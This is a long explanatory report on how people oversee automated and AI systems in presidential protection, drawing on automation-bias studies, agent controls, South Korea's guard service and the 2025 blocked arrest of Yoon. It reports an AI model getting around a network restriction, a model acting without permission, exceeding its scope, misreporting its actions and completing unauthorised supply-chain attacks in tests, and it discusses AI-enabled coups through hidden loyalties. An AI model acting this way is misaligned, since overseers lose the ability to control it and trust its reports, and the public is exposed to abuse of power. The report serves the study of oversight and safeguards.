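The directive is an internal Defense Department order, so it does not bind the Secret Service, which belongs to Homeland Security. It does bind military units that help protect the president. Trump wants a drone port on top of the new White House ballroom and says military officials asked for it, although its purpose and equipment remain unclear. If the military runs it, military and Secret Service interceptors a few hundred feet apart could operate under different rules on when a machine may fire.

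## Human approval and the ability to stop a system

A rule that an officer must approve each shot does little good if he approves whatever the machine proposes. The evidence on how well people check machines comes from outside protective services. The experiments come from passport checks, simulated military decisions, medicine and laboratory searches, and the evidence on AI agents comes from a software company and a British government institute. The calculations are illustrative.

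### What an officer needs in order to refuse

When the checkpoint camera matches a man to the watch list, an officer has to judge whether the alert is right. He needs to see both photographs, know why the man is on the list, and have enough time and skill to compare the faces. If he thinks the match is wrong, he needs the authority to let the man through, and he has to be able to use it without damaging his career.

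That last condition is probably the hardest to meet. If the officer lets the man through and the man turns out to be armed, an inquiry will name the officer, but if he turns away a harmless tourist, his superiors may never hear about it. An officer worried about his job will therefore act on the camera's alert even when he doubts it. A service can ease this pressure by judging officers on whether they checked properly, whatever the outcome, and by counting wrongful stops as errors.

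Approval can fail if any of these things is missing. The counter-drone operator at Butler had 20 minutes of training, so more authority would not have helped him much. If immigration officers believe their agency's claim that its face-scanning app outweighs a birth certificate, even a skilled officer has no grounds for disagreeing with the app.

### Approving, interrupting, reversing and shutting down

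Approval happens before a system acts. An operator can also interrupt an action under way, reverse a completed one, or shut down the whole system. The table shows how these controls apply to a drone interceptor and to a hypothetical AI agent that edits threat files.

| | Drone interceptor | Agent that edits threat files |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | An officer authorises the net | An analyst accepts an edit before the agent makes it |
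| Interrupt | The officer calls the interceptor back in flight | The analyst halts the agent partway through a batch |
| Reverse | Nobody can undo a crash | The service restores the old file |
| Shut down | No interceptor flies until someone restarts the system | Staff edit the files by hand |

A service that has one of these controls may lack the others. Restoring a file does not undo a visit that agents have already made because of the wrong version. Interrupting the system can also make things worse. If an analyst stops an AI agent halfway through merging two records, one man's threats may end up beside another man's address.

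Stopping a system also requires someone to notice the problem and act on it. On 20 September 2026, a research model that OpenAI was training offline got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took roughly another two and a half hours to stop the training run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. That delay might be tolerable for an agent sorting old files, but it would be too long for a system defending against a drone that arrives in under a minute.

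### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

People often give up a correct judgement when a machine disagrees with them. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 558 people in all. Participants briefly saw aerial images of enemies and civilians, identified one of the targets from memory and decided whether to fire a missile at it. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, most people changed their answers, and their accuracy fell substantially.

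Random advice from a machine can make an officer less accurate than he would be with the machine switched off. If he is right 70 per cent of the time on his own, the machine disagrees with him half the time, and he gives way in 60 per cent of those disagreements, his accuracy falls to 58 per cent.

Real systems are much better than random, so it matters more whether people catch their occasional mistakes. Training in AI does not guarantee that they will. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, describes a 2025 trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course in using AI, diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. The group that received sound advice throughout scored about 85 per cent, and the group that received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases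 scored about 73 per cent. This was a small trial in another profession, but doctors have more expertise in diagnosis than most officers have in comparing faces.

Checking faces is hard even for people who do it for a living. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) gave people lists of candidates that an algorithm had picked from a passport database. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, although specialist facial examiners beat both groups by 20 percentage points. Algorithms have improved since 2015, but checking their results has not become easier, because a better algorithm finds strangers who look more like the person being searched for. A protective service would therefore be wise to send doubtful matches to specialists when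 it has time.

Some people make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Briefly introducing officers to a new system could therefore make them more likely to rely on it too much, although the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not test training.

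Adding a person to a good system can make the results worse. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by a small margin of 0.23 standard deviations. Combining them tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI and to worsen them when the AI was better. This is an argument against requiring approval everywhere for the sake of accuracy, but approval at a protective service has other purposes too. For example, an officer who is worse than a facial recognition system at matching faces can still see that a newspaper columnist should not be on a watch list.

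### When approval becomes a formality

Long runs of identical answers make people careless. In the threat-file example, an analyst who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 98 per cent of the time. Similarly, if 995 of an AI agent's 1,000 requests are harmless, an officer who always clicks "yes" makes the right decision 99.5 per cent of the time. His supervisor can't tell from that record whether he read any of the requests.

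People miss rare things even when they are trying to pay attention. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images, a task that resembles baggage screening. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one. The miss rate rose to 30 per cent when tools appeared in one image in a hundred, which is still far more often than weapons appear at a real checkpoint.

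A second reviewer helps if the two people judge separately. If each misses 30 per cent of real threats and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 9 per cent. If the second sees the first one's verdict and copies it half the time, the figure rises to about 20 per cent. In practice it will be higher, because a well-hidden weapon is hard for both of them to see. If either reviewer can raise the alarm and each raises few false alarms, the total number of false alarms nearly doubles. A second reviewer is little use against a drone, when one officer may have only 25 seconds.

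Planted test cases deal with carelessness more directly. Airports already use software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of ordinary bags and then tells screeners whether they caught them. In a 2007 follow-up study, Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to help people search better for rare targets. Most failed, but short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped when targets became rare again.

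Tests also let the service estimate an officer's detection rate, which it can't do from real attacks. If an officer catches 90 of 100 planted cases, his true detection rate for such cases is probably between 82 and 95 per cent. Real attackers may be harder to spot, since they don't have to resemble the ones the test designer imagined. The tests also have to stay separate from anything that can hurt people, so that a planted drone on a radar screen can never launch a real interceptor into a crowd.

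An outside inspector could use the same method to look for abuse. She could plant a watch-list entry with no stated reason, or an order to search for a journalist's face, and see whether anyone refused. This would test whether officers will question an instruction from above, which the experiments on accuracy don't measure.

Limits on workload are simpler, but they either cost money or let some threats through. If a proper check takes five minutes, one officer can make at most 96 in an eight-hour shift. If the system produces 200 alerts, he has less than two and a half minutes for each, even without a break. The service can hire two more officers or raise the threshold so that fewer alerts reach him. A higher threshold will miss some threats, but so will an officer who has stopped reading the alerts, and a manager has to take responsibility for the threshold. Planted cases seem the best place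 to start, because they can show whether the extra staff or the higher threshold made a difference.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

A camera sends an alert and waits for an officer to respond, but an AI agent may carry out dozens of steps before anyone checks its work. The person supervising it therefore depends on the agent to request approval when it should and to report its actions accurately.

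On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed on both counts in internal tests (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI had planned to release it in October. Astra was a general-purpose model for ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex, not a protective system, and OpenAI had designed it to do harder tasks with less human help.

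GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. In some tests it carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when doing so was unsafe. It also sometimes misreported its actions, and OpenAI found more of this deceptive behaviour than in the previous model.

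Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off. The new model was less prone to what the company calls "model laziness", in which an AI gives up before finishing a task, but an agent that keeps going has to work out which obstacles it may get around. Suppose a protective service asks an agent to plan a hotel visit, and the agent can't open the guest list. It should look elsewhere if the file has moved, but stop and ask if it lacks permission. Training that rewards an agent for finishing the plan could teach it to get around the missing permission too, perhaps by using a password it found in an officer's email.

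The decision is good evidence that a model's capability can improve while operator control gets worse, but it doesn't show that this must happen. The public account concerns one model and comes mainly from what OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal, without test scores. OpenAI is investigating the cause of the regression and continuing to refine the underlying model, so a later version could improve on both capability and control.

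The UK's AI Security Institute tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, and other models in simulated cybersecurity exercises. It counted how often each completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people use. GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which had a smaller set of tests, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

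Some of the runs resemble the hotel example. The model sometimes concluded that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. In some tests it did this even after the instructions said that anything not listed was off limits. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and said that the model might have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. The percentages therefore can't predict how often the released product would do this, but the results are still a reason not to rely on written instructions alone.

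In the arrangement Kraft has described, agents send only their bigger actions to a person for approval, so the person never sees a big action that the agent has wrongly treated as minor. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of exceeding its scope at each step, it has about a 40 per cent chance of doing so at least once in a task of 50 steps. Requiring approval for every step would catch more of these errors at first, but ten such tasks would produce 500 requests, and the person would soon be clicking "yes" out of habit.

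Restricting what the agent can reach would be safer. If its account cannot open the guest list, the agent's decision about whether to open it matters much less. The service should also keep a record that the agent cannot write or alter, since an agent's own summary is poor evidence of whether it followed the rules.

### South Korea's planned controls

The Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), which belongs to South Korea's science ministry, is working on similar guidance. It said on 15 September 2026 that it was revising the *AI Security Guide* it had first published the year before. The new edition will give companies a checklist for managing AI agents, according to CNA's *South Korea to develop new security guidelines for autonomous AI agents*. It may also cover "physical AI", meaning systems that control machinery and other devices.

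*KISA, 자율 AI 에이전트 대상 보안 가이드 2.0 개발* (김, 2026) describes the planned measures, citing the Seoul Economic Daily. They fit the problems with Astra rather well. Developers would have to limit an agent's permissions and what it can access. They would also keep tamper-resistant records of its decisions and actions. A person would approve high-risk tasks in advance, and the service provider would be able to intervene or stop the agent immediately if something went wrong.

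KISA is still developing the guide and has not said when it will be released or whether it will be binding. It also plans to run proof-of-concept tests and to develop threat scenarios for industries including telecommunications, medicine and manufacturing. The tests could matter more than the checklist, because a company can tick a box for "human approval" without finding out whether its staff read the requests. 서 reported that a separate KISA project, due to finish in mid-December, will set common security standards for physical AI and further standards for five industries. The industries named so far include manufacturing, medicine and transport, but not protection.

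The Presidential Security Service's chatbot answers questions from files and, as far as the service has described it, takes no actions. The guidance would become more relevant if the service let the chatbot change records or connected it to cameras. Even then, most of the measures would strengthen the service's control over its software without restraining the service. Tamper-resistant records would also restrain the service, but only if someone outside it may read them.

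Microsoft has proposed putting a similar rule into the model so that its AI systems remain subject to human interruption and shutdown, according to *South Korea updates AI safeguards as Microsoft sets shutdown rules* (Wang, 2026). A model that accepts interruption is easier to manage than one that circumvents it. But the rule works only if the model follows it, and Astra did not reliably follow its limits. A protective service would therefore also want a switch outside the model that cuts off the model's accounts, network or power.

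### The stop button as a target

Anyone who can stop a protective system can also leave the person it protects exposed. KISA's plan would let the service provider stop an agent. That is sensible for a shopping assistant, but if a company ran a president's drone defences on the same terms, its employees could switch them off. An attacker could then bribe an employee or steal a password, and choose when the defences were switched off.

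The risk of a wrongful shutdown grows with the number of people who can shut down the system alone. Suppose 25 people can, and each has a one in a thousand chance in a given year of betraying the service or losing control of his password. The chance that at least one does is about 2.5 per cent. If any two of them have to act together, the risk is that at least two fail, and the chance of that is about 0.03 per cent if their failures are independent. That figure is too low if one break-in could expose everybody's password.

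Requiring two people to stop an interception is dangerous when an interceptor is heading for a police helicopter and must be called back at once. A service could let any officer on duty cancel a single interception but require two people to shut down the whole system. A traitor acting alone could then save only one hostile drone at a time, and the officers beside him would see him do it.

Even a one-minute shutdown may be too long, because the slower drone in the earlier example arrives in 50 seconds. The service should be able to stop the interceptors without turning off the radar, so that officers can still see the drone coming and move the protectee. Any shutdown should also set off an alarm at a second location, which would help whether the cause was a traitor or a broken cable.

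Stopping other systems does much less harm. The magnetometers and officers are still there when the checkpoint camera is off, and staff can open the files themselves when a chatbot is off. There is little reason to make either one hard to stop, as long as the staff still practise working without it.

An attacker without access to the switch could still get a system turned off by flying cheap, harmless drones near a site every evening until the guards, tired of false alarms, mute the alerts or shut the system down themselves. A two-person rule wouldn't help, because both officers would want the alarms to stop. The service could make every shutdown expire after a few minutes and require approval for any extension from a supervisor who hasn't spent the evening listening to the alarms.

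## South Korea's presidential guard and the blocked arrest of 2025

A rule that people must approve a machine's actions protects the public only if some of those people would refuse an unlawful order. In January 2025 the leaders of South Korea's Presidential Security Service twice told their staff to keep investigators from arresting President Yoon Suk Yeol. The staff complied the first time but mostly stood aside the second. Criminal trials have since produced detailed evidence of what happened inside the service, and this section relies mainly on news reports of the court findings and testimony.

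### The AI agreement of 2022

The service had started planning for AI two and a half years earlier. In July 2022 its chief, Kim Yong-hyun, signed an agreement with the science ministry to develop protective technology together, the journalist Kim reported in *Presidential Office Security to Be Managed by Artificial Intelligence*. They planned to start with X-ray screening software, and also to research a system combining guards with unmanned equipment, using secure wireless networks, AI, big data and robots. A week before the signing, the service had set up a team to promote an AI platform for protection.

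Kim Yong-hyun later became defence minister, and a search of his official residence started the dispute that led to the blockade. There is no public evidence that AI was used in the blockade. In the two arrest attempts, the guards relied on their bodies, parked vehicles and barbed wire. Yoon watched the first attempt on closed-circuit television, which requires no AI, and the service's chatbot for searching its files came more than a year later.

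### From a phone call to a blockade

Yoon declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and it lasted about six hours before lawmakers voted it down. On 8 December police came to the official compound in Hannam-dong, Seoul, to search the defence minister's residence. Park Jong-joon, who by then headed the Presidential Security Service, did not know whether he could let them in. Article 110 of the Criminal Procedure Act forbids searches of places that hold military secrets unless the person in charge agrees, and his advisers had told him it was unclear how this applied. He compromised by letting one investigator in blindfolded to watch the handover of evidence.

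Yoon had told the service to keep investigators out. When Park's deputy, Kim Seong-hoon, told him of the compromise, he telephoned Park angrily, according to 경향신문's *“들여보내지 말라니까!” 윤석열 호통 한번에, 경호처는 ‘사병’이 됐다*. Park testified that people in the service heard about the scolding and talked of Yoon trusting Kim more. Park concluded that anyone who contradicted the president would be crushed. The Seoul High Court agreed that the rebuke seemed to have changed Park's behaviour, according to 동아일보's *[단독]尹, 공수처 왔을때 “왜 이리 쉽게 뚫리냐”며 문 닫으라 지시* (2026).

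The National Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, which suspended his powers but left him in the residence with his guards. At the end of the month a court issued a warrant to detain him for questioning. Park asked for more soldiers and vehicles, and the service drew up a plan to block the road to the residence. He told senior staff that they could not let the president be taken away.

The service's legal officer and a military lawyer on secondment both reported that it had no right to block the warrant and that doing so would be a crime. They were much surer than Park's advisers had been on 8 December, but the leaders ignored them. Lee Kwang-woo, who ran the bodyguard division, had sensed the legal danger himself. He told a court that he had not dared to mention it to Park, and that he had never disobeyed a superior in 30 years in the service.

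On 3 January about 150 investigators and police officers went to the compound. The investigators came from the Corruption Investigation Office for High-ranking Officials (CIO), an independent agency. More than 200 agents and soldiers blocked them with several layers of human chains, according to Ada Derana's *South Korean presidential guards prevent arrest of impeached Yoon after tense stand-off*. The court later counted 114 soldiers among them. The soldiers were on loan to the service, and the Defence Ministry said the service controlled them.

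Some guards appeared to have guns, but nobody drew one. The court found that guards had grabbed a prosecutor by the collar and shoved him into a flower bed, and that one prosecutor's sprained wrist needed three weeks of treatment. After about five hours the investigators gave up.

Watching on his screen, Yoon complained that the officers who had come to arrest him were getting through too easily, and he told the guards to try to shut the gate. He had held no presidential powers for almost three weeks.

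### What the agents did on 15 January

A court issued a second warrant on 7 January. The CIO wrote to the service and the Defence Ministry, warning that any agent or soldier who obstructed the arrest might face criminal charges and civil claims, according to JURIST's *South Korea anti-corruption agency warns against obstruction of Yoon’s arrest* (2025). Choi Sang-mok, the acting president, promised to hold people accountable for any "unfortunate incidents", as The Korea Times reported in *Acting President Choi warns against clashes during execution of Yoon's arrest warrant* (2025).

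Park resigned on 10 January, and Choi accepted it while police were still questioning Park, according to 허's *‘尹 체포 저지’ 박종준 전 경호처장, 경찰 2차 출석*. Some later reports give the date as 7 January, probably because that was the date of the second warrant.

Kim Seong-hoon, who took over, was much more determined. He and Lee had staff build barriers from vehicles and barbed wire and practise forming human chains, according to 박's *특검, '尹 체포저지' 박종준·김성훈 항소심서 7년 구형*. Yoon told senior guards to patrol with their guns in plain view, to frighten the police. One division head was so shocked by Yoon's remarks at a lunch on 11 January that he wrote them down on his phone. According to his note, which the court later saw, Yoon told the guards to fire warning shots if the police came in.

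Thousands of investigators and police arrived before dawn on 15 January, and by about 9.30 a.m. they had passed barricades in three places. Son and Lee's *Joint probe team sets out to detain suspended South Korean President Yoon* (2025) reports that no guards were actively obstructing them and that there was no physical confrontation. But the caption of an agency photograph printed with that article mentions clashes with guards. It may refer to scuffles at the gate, where other accounts say Yoon's lawyers and some protesters got in the way. Yoon said he would comply to avoid "bloodshed" (Fortune, 2025).

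It is harder to establish whether any agents refused orders. According to the most detailed account, the OhmyNews essay *'그날' 한남동에서 무너진 것은 차벽이 아니었다*, at around 5 a.m. a section head who had been ordered to set up a wall of vehicles did nothing. Kim Seong-hoon swore at the staff and told them to get out there, but they still didn't move. Some vehicles in the barricade had their keys in them. If this account is right, some agents disobeyed direct orders by doing nothing.

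The essay also makes claims about what the guards were thinking, and it is not a court finding. The High Court made the more limited finding that Park's resignation had considerably encouraged reluctance inside the service to block the second warrant, according to OhmyNews' *'윤석열 호위무사' 김성훈 전 경호차장 징역 5년*. It is therefore well established that ordinary agents did not physically fight on 15 January, and likely that some ignored orders to do so. The reported findings do not name any agent who openly refused.

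The army unit guarding the perimeter was also hesitant. Its commander gave the investigators written approval to enter, but the unit then sent a second document saying they also needed permission from the Presidential Security Service. The service said it had not given permission.

The agents' reasons for standing aside matter for predicting what guards would do next time. Some may have decided that the law required it, while others may have feared prosecution or seen that thousands of police were coming. A guard who stands aside because he is outnumbered may well join the human chain again when only 150 people turn up. For the same reason, we can't estimate from these two mornings how often guards refuse unlawful orders. One obedient day and one disobedient day don't establish a refusal rate of one half, the figure in the earlier worked example, because much had changed in the 12 days between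 them.

### Why the courts convicted the leaders

Park's defence had some legal basis, since the compound was a protected zone and Article 110 lets the person in charge refuse some searches. According to KBS World's *Ex-Secret Service Chief Denies Breaking Law to Shield Yoon from Arrest*, he cited the Presidential Security Act, said he had believed that the investigators were acting illegally by entering without his permission, and argued that he had at worst made an error of judgement.

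The Seoul Central District Court rejected this defence on 9 July 2026. It accepted that Park was the person in charge of the compound, but under Article 110 he could refuse a search only if it would seriously harm the national interest. The court held that detaining a suspended president who was suspected of leading an insurrection would not cause such harm.

The court also ruled that the blockade was not protection. It reasoned that protection means removing threats to the protectee's life and property, and that a lawful warrant is not a threat to his person, as Choi reported in *‘Blocking the Arrest of Yoon Suk-yeol’ Presidential Security Service executives receive prison* (2026). Under this ruling, a guard may stop a kidnapper at the gate but not an investigator with a valid warrant, even though both have come to take the president away against his will.

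The leaders had good reason to know that they could not lawfully block the warrant. The legal officer had repeatedly told Park and Kim Seong-hoon that they had no basis for doing so, and the investigators had shown the original warrant at the scene. Park was also familiar with warrants as a former deputy head of the national police. The court held that officials have a duty to refuse an unlawful order, so Yoon's instructions did not excuse them.

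The High Court ruled on the appeals on 28 October 2026. It reduced two of the sentences, and three of the four had become final by 5 November, according to The Korea Times' *3-year prison term finalized for ex-PSS chief for obstructing Yoon's arrest* (2026).

| Official | Post in January 2025 | District court | High Court | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park Jong-joon | Chief until 10 January | 4 years | 3 years | Final |
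| Kim Seong-hoon | Deputy chief, then acting chief | 5 years | 5 years | Appealed to the Supreme Court |
| Lee Kwang-woo | Head of the bodyguard division | 2½ years | 2 years | Final |
| Kim Shin | Head of security for the president's family | 1 year, suspended for 2 years | Unchanged | Final |

Park and Lee admitted everything on appeal, which helped them. Kim Seong-hoon still disputed how far he had been involved, but the High Court said he had played the central part in organising the resistance. He told the judges in tears that he was no legal expert and had thought a guard's job was to complete his mission whatever the circumstances, according to SBS's *'윤석열 체포방해' 박종준 2심서 징역 7년 구형…"개인 보디가드 아냐"*. A guard who thinks this way protects the public from an unlawful order no better than an obedient machine would.

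In January 2026, Yoon himself received a five-year sentence for obstructing his arrest and for other offences, including bypassing the cabinet before declaring martial law. The High Court raised it to seven years in April, and the Supreme Court made that final on 9 July, the day of the guards' first verdict. According to Xinhua's *Sentence for former S. Korean president Yoon increased to 7 years* (2026), the High Court held that blocking the first arrest attempt was both obstruction and abuse of power, while the second involved only abuse of power. In a separate case, Yoon received a life sentence for insurrection, which he has appealed.

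In August 2026 a special prosecutor also indicted four lawmakers from Yoon's party on charges of obstructing the arrest, as 윤 reported in *'尹 체포방해' 김기현·권영진·나경원·윤상현 재판행* (2026).

### The phone records

The service also ran the secure phones that senior officials used. After martial law ended, Park used a remote logout function to delete data from the phones of Yoon and two other officials. A lower court acquitted him of destroying evidence, but on 14 October 2026 the High Court overturned the acquittal and sentenced him to another year, according to The Korea Times' *High court overturns acquittal of ex-PSS chief over phone data deletion* (2026).

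Kim Seong-hoon's five-year sentence covers a similar order about the phones of three military commanders. He called it a routine security measure for people who had been removed from their duties. The High Court didn't believe him, partly because of a statement by the head of the support division and documents written by the service's staff, according to 박's *'尹 체포영장 집행 방해' 박종준 전 경호처장, 항소심서 징역 4년→3년…1년 감형*.

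The phones are a closer analogy to AI than the human chain is, although no AI was involved here either. Holding the compound took more than 200 people, but one person can use a remote logout function to erase data from several phones.

### Which checks failed and which worked

The service's lawyers gave the right advice to people who were already planning to break the law. They apparently could not stop the plan or make anyone outside the service read their reports. Legal advice does little to check a protective service if the only people who hear it are free to ignore it.

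Impeachment also did not end Yoon's influence over the people around him. He had lost his formal powers, and the service now answered to an acting president, but he still lived in the compound and could telephone the service's leaders, watch the cameras and invite senior guards to lunch.

The first warrant failed because the people serving it were outnumbered. A court has no force of its own, and the soldiers who might have changed the outcome were standing in the human chain. For the second attempt, the authorities sent thousands of people and warned individual guards that they could be personally liable. The service's chief, Park, had also resigned. These changes all happened within 12 days, so no one can say how much each contributed, although the High Court gave Park's resignation a good deal of credit.

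The criminal courts worked, but slowly. In February 2025 prosecutors rejected a third police request to arrest Kim Seong-hoon, who was still running the service (The Korea Times, *Prosecutors reject 3rd request to arrest acting presidential security chief*, 2025). The first verdict against the service's leaders came 18 months after the 3 January blockade. The next chief who is ordered to block an arrest will know that Park went to prison for doing so.

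The deterrent is weaker for junior staff. All four defendants were senior, and the lowest-ranking of them got a suspended sentence. The district court held it against Kim Seong-hoon that he had exposed his own staff to legal danger, according to 아시아투데이's *‘윤석열 체포방해’ 박종준 前 경호처장, 1심 징역 4년 법정구속*. It seems fair to punish the leaders most, but a junior agent might reasonably conclude that he can obey orders and his superiors will be held responsible.

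### The reforms of May 2025

The service announced its own reforms on 20 May 2025, under a new acting chief, Ahn Kyung-ho. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Presidential Security Service restructures, aims to be 'world's best security agency'* (2025), the service had already created one new post and was seeking three other changes.

| Reform | Position in May 2025 | What it might have changed in January |
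|---|---|---|
| A compliance officer | Post created in a reorganisation | Little, unless the officer could report outside the service |
| An external auditor | Needed a change in the law | Little on the day, but more scrutiny of records afterwards |
| The chief must attend the National Assembly | The service was seeking it | Lawmakers could have questioned Park before 3 January |
| A legal duty of political neutrality | The service was seeking it | Agents would have had another legal reason to refuse |

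Only the compliance officer was in place when the service made its announcement, and that post came from an internal reorganisation, not a new law. It is unclear whether the other three have since become law.

The post of compliance officer is probably the least useful of the four if the officer only gives advice. The service already had a legal officer in January 2025, and his advice was correct. A compliance officer would be a stronger check if he had to send the National Assembly or a court a copy of any warning the chief overruled. Park might then have hesitated, because the warning would have been public, or at least seen by people Yoon could not scold.

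Compulsory attendance at parliament looks more promising, since lawmakers could have asked Park about his plans in the days between the warrant and the first arrest attempt. He could have refused to answer or said the plans were secret. But if a committee had read him the relevant article, he would have found it harder to say later that he had merely misjudged the law.

The service also opened an anonymous bulletin board for its staff. According to the essay in OhmyNews, an internal board carried a clear statement before the second arrest attempt that blocking a court's warrant was illegal. An agent who privately doubts an order is more likely to stand aside if he knows his colleagues doubt it too.

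### If the blockade had needed fewer people

A human chain requires many people, and on 15 January Kim Seong-hoon apparently could not find enough. The system that the service and the science ministry proposed in 2022, which included robots and unmanned equipment, might let a few people guard a site that now needs many. That would be a good reason to build it, but it would also make an unlawful order easier to carry out.

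Suppose that 20 of 200 guards were loyalists who would obey any order. They could not have held the compound against thousands of police. But if five people could lock the gates, direct the cameras and fly the drones, 20 would be enough for four shifts. A commander who wanted to break the law would pick the loyalists, though five guards chosen at random would almost never all be loyalists. Some guards may well have been that loyal. The OhmyNews essay describes an agent who called for a gun at a meeting two days before the arrest, although he had disappeared by the time the police came.

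Unarmed machines would probably not have kept the police out for long. On 15 January officers cut through barbed wire and used ladders to climb over buses, and they could have got past a locked gate in much the same way. To stop thousands of police officers, a system would have to be able to hurt them. When Yoon talked about warning shots, the guards still had to decide whether to fire. An armed system that followed its operator's orders would have taken that decision away from them, which is a strong reason not to connect weapons to a system that a few people can run.

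A machine might also mistake a lawful arrest for an attack. On camera, people climbing over a barricade before dawn look like intruders whether or not they have a warrant. The district court's distinction depends on a judge's decision, which no sensor at the gate can detect. The service would need a rule for standing its systems down when investigators arrive with a warrant. Attackers could forge a warrant, so the guards would have to confirm with the court that it is real, and the chief shouldn't be able to ignore the court's answer unilaterally.

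Park's resignation made his staff reluctant to block the arrest, but software that had accepted commands from Park would have accepted them from Kim Seong-hoon the next morning. The CIO's letters would not have affected the software, but they might have worked better on its operators than on the guards, because five people at control desks are easier to identify and prosecute than 200 in a human chain. How well the letters worked would depend on whether the operators expected the president to lose.

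A smaller team would also leave fewer witnesses. The trials drew on the lawyers' reports, the division head's note of the lunch and documents written by junior staff. If each participant had a 2 per cent chance of keeping a record that later reached a court, the chance of at least one such record would be 98 per cent with 200 people but only 10 per cent with five. Automatic logs could make up for the missing records, provided that the service's leaders could not delete them as Park deleted the data on the phones.

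## Systems and suppliers that refuse certain uses

South Korea's presidential guards stood aside at the second arrest attempt, which an obedient machine would not have done. A developer could build a system that refuses unlawful orders, and a supplier could write limits on use into its contract. The evidence on both approaches consists of a forecast, a legal proposal, laboratory experiments and a dispute over a US military contract, all from outside protective services. The calculations are illustrative.

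### Seizing power with fewer people

Even a dictator depends on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to help him. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this dependence, even in established democracies. The paper comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies very advanced AI, and its argument is a forecast about systems that surpass top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. All three of the risk factors it identifies require AI much more advanced than 2025 systems, though many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

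The risk factor closest to protective work is a workforce of machines openly loyal to one leader. In one scenario, military officials buy robots to replace soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both him and the law, but nobody settles which takes priority, so in some situations the robots carry out his illegal orders, even if nobody was planning a coup when they arrived.

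Another risk factor is hidden loyalty, in which a system could appear to serve the public while secretly serving one person. Forethought considers the heads of AI companies a likelier source of this than officials or foreign governments. The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. If only a few executives or officials could use the most capable systems, they might use them to plan a takeover or break into machines that the army already owns. They might not need to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

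Forethought wants developers to write rules against helping with coups into their models' specifications and their government contracts. It also wants them to let outsiders test whether the models follow those rules, audit the models for hidden loyalties, and secure them against the company's senior executives. It says governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. Even a powerful leader has a reason to accept such limits, because a rival might otherwise gain control of the AI first.

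One objection is that guards do a lot of physical work. They search bags, drive cars and stand in front of people, and a ruler with loyal software would still need mechanics to keep his drones flying. Forethought concedes that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at all tasks. For now, the argument applies better to surveillance and desk work than to physical guard work.

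Another objection is that a plotter could not trust the machines. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it sometimes misreported its own actions, and few people would rely on an assistant like that to carry out a coup. Forethought accepts that obviously unreliable systems would deter plotters. However, a system with hidden flaws would not deter them, and a coup that relied on one might succeed at first.

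A ruler also gains less by replacing people who would have obeyed him anyway, as the South Korean guards did at the first arrest attempt. But he cannot know in advance who will obey, and that uncertainty may deter him from trying.

The forecast is most persuasive about the direction of the change. The size of the danger depends on capabilities that do not exist yet and on how quickly cautious institutions would adopt them. A protective service has reason to care much sooner, because an official can misuse gates, cameras and drones without superhuman AI.

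### Law-following AI

An AI agent that faithfully serves the person it works for may also commit crimes for him. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers of agents for high-stakes settings such as government make them loyal only within the law, so that they refuse illegal orders. The paper uses "agent" to mean a system that can do anything a human expert can do in front of a computer, as LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* explains. A checkpoint camera falls far short of that definition, but a system that ran a whole residence from one desk would be closer.

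The agent would follow a broad set of existing laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, but it would not have to follow every law. In the comments under an earlier post, *Law-Following AI 1*, O'Keefe wrote that requiring it to follow every law would be hard and unnecessary. A critic there argued that an AI designed to follow human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway, so developers might do better to encode what people want. For a protective service, that raises the problem of whose preferences count, because a system that follows the operator's preferences will help him block the arrest.

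Older proposals for lawful machines involved translating statutes into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think language models can instead read laws as written. *Law-Following AI 1* defines a law-following system as one that interprets its set of laws with the methods lawyers use, as if those laws applied to it as they would to a person. The system does this whether or not the person it works for wants it to.

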